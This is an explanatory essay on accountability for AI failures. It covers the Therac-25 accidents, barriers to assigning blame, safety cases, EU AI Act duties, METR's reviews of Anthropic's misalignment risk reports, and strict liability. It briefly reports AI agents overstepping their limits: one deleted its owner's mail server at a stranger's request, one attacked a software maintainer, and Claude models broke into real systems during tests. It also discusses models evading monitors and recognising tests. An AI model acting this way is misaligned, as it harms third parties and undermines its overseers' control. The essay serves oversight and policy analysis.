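# Accountability for AI failures: who answers, how blame is divided and how errors are corrected

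## What accountability means and why computer systems strain it

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) failures is the practice of making people answer when an AI system causes harm or falls short of reasonable expectations. After a failure, someone has to find the people whose decisions led to it, divide the blame among them, and correct the error, both for the person harmed and for anyone else the same fault would affect. One of these tasks can be done without the others. A company may pay a victim without finding out what went wrong, and victims may go unpaid even after an investigator has established the exact cause.

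In political speech, "accountability" is a loose term of approval for institutions that behave openly and fairly. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined it more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, and writers on AI have since borrowed his definition. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

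Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He preferred the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot impose a penalty but can still win redress for people. Transparency is therefore not enough. A company that publishes a long technical report on its AI model has been open about it, but has not yet given an account to anyone with the standing to question it. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, although Bovens added that it also has a preventive role, since people who expect to have to explain themselves may act differently.

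### The basic terms in one case

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who could have repaid it, because its scoring model matched the applicant to the record of a namesake who defaulted. The company that built the model is the developer (the "provider" in EU law). The bank, which put the model to use in its business, is the deployer. The loan officer who read the score and confirmed the refusal is the user, and the applicant is the victim.

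Nearly everyone here is causally responsible. The developer wrote the routine that matches names to records, the bank bought the model, and the officer pressed the key. That does not make them all blameworthy, because blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and had no adequate excuse. An engineer who knew that the routine confused namesakes and released it anyway is to blame, but the officer, who saw only a number and could not check it, probably is not.

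Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept another sanction. The law can impose it on a party that nobody blames, as strict liability does, and can spare a blameworthy party if courts do not recognise the kind of loss involved. Answerability is a duty to give reasons for what happened. The bank owes the applicant reasons for the refusal even if it took every sensible precaution. If the applicant can get nothing more than a letter, the bank is at most answerable. It is accountable if the applicant can then go to a regulator that can demand the bank's records and order a new decision.

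In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish an accountable party, who steps forward to answer, from a liable party, who steps forward to compensate. Drawing on Bovens, they list four questions that any working scheme has to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Even "to whom" can be hard to settle. If the bank's model confuses namesakes more often in a community where many families share a few surnames, the bank may owe an account to that whole community, which it exposed to a higher risk, or only to the applicant it refused.

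### Acting before the harm and after it

People can try to prevent AI failures through assurance, which means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for its use. If a failure causes harm, the remedy can be compensation, reversal of a decision, repair or withdrawal of the system, or a sanction.

Assurance can prevent the harm altogether. If the bank had tested its model on pairs of people with the same name before launch, the applicant would have got the loan. But the tester has to think of that case in advance and judge from a limited set of trials how the model will behave with the public. A remedy doesn't depend on this foresight. Once the applicant complains, the bank has a specific error to correct and can reverse its decision, though someone else may have bought the house by then.

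The engineer Nancy Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, gives reasons to distrust numerical risk estimates, a common form of assurance. In thirty years of investigating accidents that involved software, or reading reports on them, Leveson found that in every case somebody had used such an estimate to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. All of these systems had failed, so the cases cannot show how often risk estimates are sound. Leveson's other example, the US Navy's submarine safety programme SUBSAFE, is more favourable to assurance. The programme accepts only verifiable statements as evidence, which excludes probabilities about the future. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that belonged to the programme. Other things about submarines also changed over that period, but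 no system of compensation could have protected the crews as well.

### Four barriers, and a radiation machine

Computers were complicating accountability well before machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were losing accountability as they handed consequential work to computers. She named four barriers: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. A series of accidents in the 1980s with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how each one works.

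Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Eleven went into service in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks, independent of the computer, to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate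 all of them on the Therac-25 and left much of the checking to software.

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. One of the program's routines had already registered data entry as complete and was setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It missed the correction made during that time, so the beam kept its X-ray settings. A separate routine detected the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed 180 rads, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot of about one centimetre.

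The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose anybody. The centre put it back into service. On 11 April, after the same sequence of keystrokes, the machine burned a second patient, who died three weeks later. The centre's own physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when the editing was fast.

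**Many hands.** The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person is at fault for a harm only if they both caused it and acted wrongly in causing it. Computers tend to split these conditions between different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the designer or programmer is typically the one who acted wrongly, while the user is the one who caused the harm. In Tyler the operator's keystrokes set off the overdose, but correcting a typing slip is not misconduct, and an operator in one of the accidents testified that instructors had described an overdose as virtually impossible. A single programmer had written the software over several years, partly from routines for older machines, and AECL had chosen to do without the interlocks. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the centre's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor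 was broken. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the regulator.

Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. This is hard to dispute as engineering, but it makes accountability difficult because every contributor can truthfully say that others contributed too. Nissenbaum advised presuming that someone is responsible unless a careful inquiry concludes that the malfunction was nobody's fault.

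Programmers often describe bugs as a natural hazard of any large system, and if bugs are inevitable, it seems unfair to blame anyone for one. The history of the Therac-20, an older AECL machine, weakens that excuse. Its software contained the same error as the Therac-25's. At the University of Chicago, new classes of students edited the settings in unusual ways and kept blowing fuses, but the hardware interlocks held the beam off and no patient was harmed. Leveson and Turner agree that there will always be another bug, but conclude that designers must make the whole machine safe in spite of software errors. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 had left out residual programming errors and had put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion without justification. Even if the bug was excusable, a forum could have demanded reasons for the decision to leave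 bugs out of the analysis.

**Blaming the computer.** The computer is often the most immediate cause of a harm, and it does work that a person used to answer for. Nissenbaum compared blaming it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes developing ways to hold an AI system itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable, because a harmful system may have no owner whom anyone can find. The Therac-25 did not raise this problem because its maker was known throughout.

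Most early accounts of the accidents blamed a software error and made the mistake of looking no further than the machine. AECL had also focused on a single part after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers suspected a faulty switch, though they could not reproduce the failure. They modified the design, which did not fix the actual cause, and the company wrote to hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe that the machine was at fault, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as the reason.

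**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for the harm those products do, typically in licence terms. The Therac-25 fits this barrier only in part, because AECL claimed proprietary rights in the software design but was still sued. A patient who lost a breast and the use of an arm in the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, sued AECL and the hospital, and the parties settled. In a suit over one of the accidents, lawyers tried to question the programmer. AECL gave them no information about the programmer, none of the employees they examined could describe the programmer's training or experience, and the parties settled before the programmer testified. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, adds that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the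 software. Nissenbaum's recommendation to keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate addresses cases like this, where a company can pay compensation without explaining what happened.

### What machine learning changed

The Therac-25 ran on rules that a person had written, whereas a machine-learning system derives its behaviour statistically from data. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined the four barriers to accountability in light of this difference. They concluded that all four remain and that machine learning has made them harder to overcome.

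More people now have a hand in building a computer system. Different groups may formulate the problem, gather the data, choose a type of model, train it many times, pick the version that scores best, and monitor it in use. A skewed dataset at the start can cause harm several stages later. Developers also build on models that other companies have trained, each the work of many people. The makers design these models for general purposes, and when a buyer applies one to a specific task, it may be unclear who should have checked that it was suitable. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing these harms as a technical problem that people can solve, and they suggest audits at each stage instead of one at the end. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that, in the models that now answer questions and carry out tasks, training combines many people's contributions into a single set of numerical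 weights. A flaw in any one contribution, such as a badly worded guideline, therefore reaches every deployment of the model at once unless a later safeguard catches it.

The excuse that bugs are inevitable has changed most, because it has become partly true. In 1996 a programmer who called an error a bug may simply have been dodging blame. But a statistical model is bound to make some mistakes, and specialists distrust one that makes none on its training data, since it has probably memorised the examples and will do badly on new ones. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a patient's cancer, the developer can reply that errors at this rate were expected and that the system is working as specified. If the patient objects that an average does not explain an individual case, the developer can call that case a bug, and still nobody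 is accountable for it.

Somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, that the system should examine these patients, and whether a doctor would look at the scans again. Because some errors are inevitable, the case for blaming anyone over a single missed tumour is weaker, but the people who made those decisions still have a duty to give reasons for them. How much care the law expects of them is a separate matter.

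Computer systems also give developers new things to blame. Developers can point to a mathematical guarantee and treat the margin of error it permits as unavoidable, although someone chose that margin. They can blame chance, since changing the order of a model's training examples can alter how well it finds tumours. They can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues cite Tesla, which they say attributed accidents involving its driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, to misuse when its own description of the product had left the proper use unclear. Companies can also refuse independent auditors by citing trade secrecy. This protection from ownership matters more than it used to, because outsiders can learn little about a trained model without access to it.

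Cooper and colleagues argue from concepts, known cases and invented examples, and they do not measure how often any barrier defeats a claim. They also offer a counterexample, which shows that what counts as unavoidable depends partly on what people are prepared to demand. Computer scientists could have treated discriminatory results as an unavoidable consequence of biased historical data, but many came to expect developers to correct for the bias and built methods for doing so.

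AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, have since made the barriers to accountability harder to overcome. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. That person made the request, the owner had set the agent running, and the designers had built an agent that did not reliably distinguish its owner from other people. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that under some conditions an arrangement of people, systems and institutions contains nobody who could fill the actor's place in Bovens's definition. They drew up a list of 20 such conditions from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software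 maintainer who had rejected its code, and the person operating it could not be identified. They applied their own list, and only to this one case. They also accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would be one such change.

People disagree about how accountability for AI should work, and five views recur. Advocates of assurance want developers and deployers to show that a system is safe enough before they release it. Advocates of strict liability want the developer to pay for the harm its system does, even if no one was careless. Others put the main responsibility on the businesses and individuals who use AI, because they choose the task and can check the result. Some philosophers, following Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument, hold that learning systems cause some harms for which no one can fairly be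 blamed. Some safety investigators would avoid assigning blame because they believe people disclose more about a failure when they do not fear punishment.

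## Prevention first: assurance before release

Advocates of assurance start with harms that no payment can undo. Both patients whom the Therac-25 burned in Tyler died, so money could only have reached their families. Payment also falls short when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion releases a model that has a one in a hundred chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the owners can lose at most $1 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives them only a fiftieth of the incentive to be careful that the danger would justify. A regulator who demands evidence before release does not have to rely on the company's ability to pay afterwards.

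Another argument for assurance before release is that blame can be hard to assign fairly after a failure. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software routine tried to fit a number into a format too small for it and crashed. The routine was needed only before lift-off, to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, but the designers had left it running in case of a short delay. The crash hit a standby copy of the software first, and the active copy, which was running the same computation, crashed almost immediately afterwards. The guidance software then steered by bad data, the rocket veered and broke up, and the direct losses came to about $370 million. The inquiry board found that nobody had fully analysed or understood the decision to leave the routine running. Programmers,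 requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault, but each had looked only at their own part of the project. Nobody held any individual or team directly responsible.

Kroll thinks this outcome was avoidable, since an organisation can make its leaders explicitly responsible in advance. If a named manager had signed a statement that the routine was safe to run after lift-off, the board could have asked that manager what the statement was based on. Without a signature, every engineer could truthfully reply that the question was someone else's responsibility, and singling one out would have been arbitrary.

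An engineer who knows of a dangerous fault and hides it is to blame, even if reporting it was not part of the job. Some advocates therefore go too far when they hold that blame is fair only where somebody assigned the duty beforehand. Assigned duties matter most in the more common case, where nobody knew of the fault and the dispute is over who should have looked for it.

### A small safety case

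Assurance has six steps. The developer or deployer states a claim about the system, tests it, and documents the results and the reasoning. Outsiders check the work, a named person accepts the remaining risk, and staff monitor the system once it is in use. The resulting document, often called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

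A pharmacy chain might want a chat assistant on its website to tell customers whether they can take a non-prescription medicine alongside their prescribed ones. The assistant would answer yes, no, or "ask our pharmacist", and the dangerous error would be to say yes when the combination is unsafe.

| Step | What the chain does | What a later inquiry would ask |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Claims that, for adults asking about the 300 medicines it sells, the assistant gives a wrong yes less than once in 10,000 questions | Did the claim cover this customer and this question? |
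| Test | Puts 30,000 questions with known answers to the assistant, which gives no wrong yes | Did the test questions resemble the ones customers ask? |
| Document | Files the model version, the questions, the results and the argument from them to the claim | Did the website run the version in the file? |
| Outside check | Pays a hospital pharmacologist with no stake in the chain to repeat a sample and look for gaps | What could the pharmacologist see, and what warnings followed? |
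| Accept the remaining risk | Has the chief pharmacist sign for it by name | What did the chief pharmacist know when signing? |
| Monitor | Has staff read 500 conversations a week, with the power to switch the assistant off | Had the fault already shown itself, and who read those conversations? |

The figure of 30,000 comes from the chance of seeing no wrong yeses in *n* independent questions, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate of wrong yeses is *p*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is just under 30,000. After a run of that length with no wrong yeses, the chain can rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse with the customary 95 per cent confidence. A single wrong yes would raise the number of questions needed to about 47,000.

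Even a true claim leaves some risk. If customers ask two million questions a year, an error rate just under the limit produces nearly 200 wrong yeses. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with how often customers make mistakes with only the leaflet in the box. Testing can't settle that question, so the signature is a separate step.

Now suppose that a customer who takes warfarin asks whether aspirin is all right with "my blood thinner". The assistant says yes, and the customer suffers a serious bleed. The claim covered the question, so the inquiry turns to the test. If every test question named the prescribed drug and none used everyday words for it, the arithmetic was right but applied to the wrong questions. If the pharmacologist had pointed this out and the chief pharmacist signed anyway, the inquiry will concentrate on the signature. And if staff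 had read three similar conversations the month before and left the assistant running, it will concentrate on the monitoring. (How much testing the law demands is a separate question.)

The submarine programme SUBSAFE accepts only observations as evidence, not inferences. Under that rule, the record that the assistant answered 30,000 listed questions on a given date without a wrong yes would count, but the 1 in 10,000 would not, because it is a prediction about future customers. A reader can apply the same rule to any safety case.

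### Four roles inside the company

A pharmacy chain can decide in an afternoon who signs off, but the decision is harder in a company with thousands of staff and several models in training at once. The EU sets out a procedure for this in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define four responsibilities for managing that risk and assign them to people or bodies within their organisation.

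Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, and normally falls to a board committee or another independent body. Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response when something goes wrong. It falls to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who pass parts of it to their managers. Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking how they manage the risks. A chief risk officer might do this, but under the code, that person should not run the business activities that produce the risk. Risk assurance means telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate. An internal auditor would typically do this, with outside assessors where appropriate.

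Responsibilities are divided so that the person who gains from a release does not also judge the evidence for it. A head of product who owns the risk has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favourably. The risk officer and the auditor have less incentive to do so, provided that their pay and promotion do not depend on the head of product.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The report combines a legal reading of the text with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. The developer's safety and security framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, must describe the allocation of responsibility. After an incident, an investigator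 can therefore start from a written list of who held which role.

The report also covers two neighbouring measures, without which the list could be a mere formality. Measure 8.2 obliges the developer to give each role-holder staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because an auditor who cannot run the model has to take the product team's word for the results. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, in which people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. An outsider would find this much harder to verify than a budget.

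### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act itself divides duties between companies, as Measure 8.1 does within one company, and the duties are heaviest for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among these uses, so the bank that confused an applicant with a namesake would fall under the rules.

The provider, which built the scoring model, has the longer list of duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check that its data are suitable, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write instructions for the bank and design the model so that a person can oversee it. It must also assess whether the model conforms to the Act before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. When the provider has built on someone else's general-purpose model, it needs information from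 that model's developer. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code must supply such providers with documentation within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay.

The bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, make sure its input data are relevant, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses such a system. It must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and suspend the system if it finds a serious risk. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. By leaving its loan officer unable to check the score, the bank would have breached a duty that the Act explicitly places on deployers. A bank that sells the model under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties as well.

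The pharmacy's safety case included an outside review, but these rules mostly don't require an outside body to look at the file before a model goes on sale. For credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, although a regulator can demand the file later.

The rules have also been delayed. They were originally due to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, followed in 2026. The amended Act sets the binding dates, but under the proposed ones neither the bank nor its supplier owes any of these high-risk duties yet. The Omnibus also bans apps that generate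 non-consensual intimate images, starting this month.

### How METR judged Anthropic's risk report

The most thorough public tests of outside assurance in 2026 took place without any of these deadlines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

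Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another, supported by four further claims, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

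METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

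The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

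These judgements can both be true, because a conclusion may be correct even when the argument for it is poor. To cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a model has to be able to do it, be disposed to do it, and get past the people and software watching it. If any one of these conditions fails, the risk is low. Anthropic had made arguments about all three. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the first, the limits of what the models could do, and put much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. That reassurance weakens as models improve, so the agreement covers the models of July 2026 and provides little evidence about their successors.

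METR had reached a similar split verdict in the spring. In a May review of Anthropic's February report on the danger of models automating research and development, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the framing was doubtful, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

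Public use provides good evidence, but a developer can collect it only by exposing the public to possible harm, which is a problem for anyone who wants assurance before release. When the possible harm is a wrong loan decision, a small, closely monitored trial release may be a reasonable way to learn. It is much less reasonable when nobody could compensate for the harm, which is the case that motivated the argument for prevention.

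By November METR had far better access, including extensive non-public data and a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped it up. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached it. A warning threshold is useful only if people can agree on when a model has crossed it, and here neither Anthropic nor METR could rule out either answer.

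METR's readers did not share its better access. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders mostly have to trust METR that those conclusions follow from the evidence.

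### Paperwork, and assessors who do not pay

Critics say assurance rewards producing documents. The Therac-25 had a safety analysis, and its maker's assurances helped persuade the hospital in Yakima to discount a patient's burn. A bad safety case can therefore be worse than none. Kroll points to the many data breaches at organisations certified as complying with best practice. A certificate shows that a company followed a list of requirements, but the list may omit something important.

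There may not yet be a list worth following for advanced AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Anthropic's eight numbered claims provide some of the structure Cotra asks for, but numbering the claims does not provide a way to test them, and METR's complaint was largely about the evidence.

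METR's reviews also fall short of Bovens's definition of accountability. METR can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but it cannot impose consequences or delay a release, so its assessments only inform people. By the time METR found in May that the February report did not support its own conclusion, Claude Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months. Anthropic's own rules are also a weaker safeguard than they used to be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its revised safety policy abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

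Independence has drawn the sharpest criticism. Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses. METR takes no cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Gyges considers this lack of independence the most serious problem, and adds a lesser objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges writes as a polemicist and attributes motives to both organisations without demonstrating them. The objection about dismissal doesn't depend on those motives or on METR's ties to the industry.

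METR (2026) is open about how much these arrangements can constrain its work. Its September summary on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, alongside background on earlier models. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten business days of access for them. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

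Even a fully independent assessor may have little to lose by being wrong. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system under EU rules. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. The court left any liability towards patients to national law. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the implants had come off the market.

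Defenders of assurance can reply that all of this calls for better assessors, and that some improvements have begun. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's pilot study earlier that year, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and an assessor with several subjects can more easily risk displeasing one of them.

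There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps uncover failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. They then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing material for an outside reviewer led Anthropic to the missed transcripts before METR had examined anything, though this is a single episode and the company might have found them anyway.

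Access still depends on Anthropic's consent, and the company has not done all it could to reduce that dependence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so. A law could go further by having a regulator choose the assessor and pay the fee from a levy on developers. The assessor would then lose nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and the developer could not end the engagement.

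Making assessors liable for careless work is the hardest repair to design. An assessor who must pay for negligence has a reason to insist on seeing the evidence before signing. But neither a nonprofit with 35 staff nor the billion-dollar developer could pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin might lead the nonprofit to hedge every sentence or refuse the work. A more workable rule might cap the damages, require insurance, and let the regulator bar an assessor who signed without examining the evidence. A court could enforce this rule only if the assessor had recorded what they examined and what they took on trust, as METR did in October.

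## Payment after harm: strict liability for developers

Assurance works only if somebody judges the evidence correctly before release. Under strict liability, the developer pays however good that evidence looked. If the pharmacy's chat assistant tells a customer on warfarin that aspirin is safe, and the customer takes it and has a bleed, the customer shouldn't have to find out whether the tests were poor or the chief pharmacist signed off too readily. The customer should only have to show that the system caused the bleed and, under most versions of the rule, that it was defective.

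The main argument for strict liability is that developers can do more than customers to reduce the risk. A developer chooses the training data, sees the test results and can change the model, while the customer sees only a chat window. A developer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to look for them, including ones no regulator has thought to ask about. It can also decide for itself which precautions are worth the money.

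Victims are poorly placed to prove that a developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody outside a frontier laboratory can see the design, training and safety choices that a claimant would have to criticise. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses, which can do little to test or repair the underlying model.

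Developers can also spread the cost. If a model causes $10 million of harm a year and has 50 million subscribers, compensating every victim adds 20 cents a year to each subscription. Without compensation, the same harm might cost a few dozen people their savings. The European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted a version of this argument in their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whose preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

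Strict liability comes in a milder and a harsher form. Product liability, the milder form, requires the victim to show that the product was defective. Under the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, the victim need only show that the activity caused the harm. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* applies the blasting rule to advanced AI, arguing that a serious risk may remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. The distinction matters most for errors a model makes while working as designed. The developer of the tumour detector with 94 per cent accuracy would pay for every missed tumour under the blasting rule, but under product liability it would pay only if the detector was less safe than patients were entitled to expect.

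### What a $3 million safeguard is worth

Suppose a developer can buy a $3 million safeguard that halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would buy it. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it would skip the safeguard, which reduces its own expected loss only from $1 million to $0.5 million.

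Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis. The firm's expected saving from the safeguard is the reduction in the probability of harm, here 1 in 2,000, multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. The safeguard therefore pays for itself only if the firm has at least $6 billion to lose. The largest AI developers are worth far more than that, so in this example strict liability would give them a financial reason to adopt it. But much of a company's market value would probably vanish on the day of a catastrophe, before victims could collect. A company can also put its riskiest project into a subsidiary with few assets.

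Where developers can pay for the harm they cause, strict liability can deter releases that a negligence rule would allow. Suppose a model is expected to cause $5 million of harm even after its developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, and that releasing it would earn $4 million before any damages. Under strict liability the developer would expect to pay for that harm, so it would do better to hold the model back. Under negligence it would release the model, because it would owe nothing after taking those precautions.

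### Insurance and its limits

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as drivers must. Suppose the billion-dollar developer must have $10 billion of cover before it can release its model. An insurer that aims to break even would charge $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The safeguard costs $3 million and saves the developer $5 million in premiums, so the developer now buys it.

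For this to work, the insurer has to know whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. If it can't tell, it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, so being careful saves a developer nothing. That is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured developer at least has some of its own money at stake. Motor insurers can learn from millions of past claims, but an underwriter has no record of AI catastrophes to work from. METR had far better access to Anthropic than an ordinary underwriter could expect, and still wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

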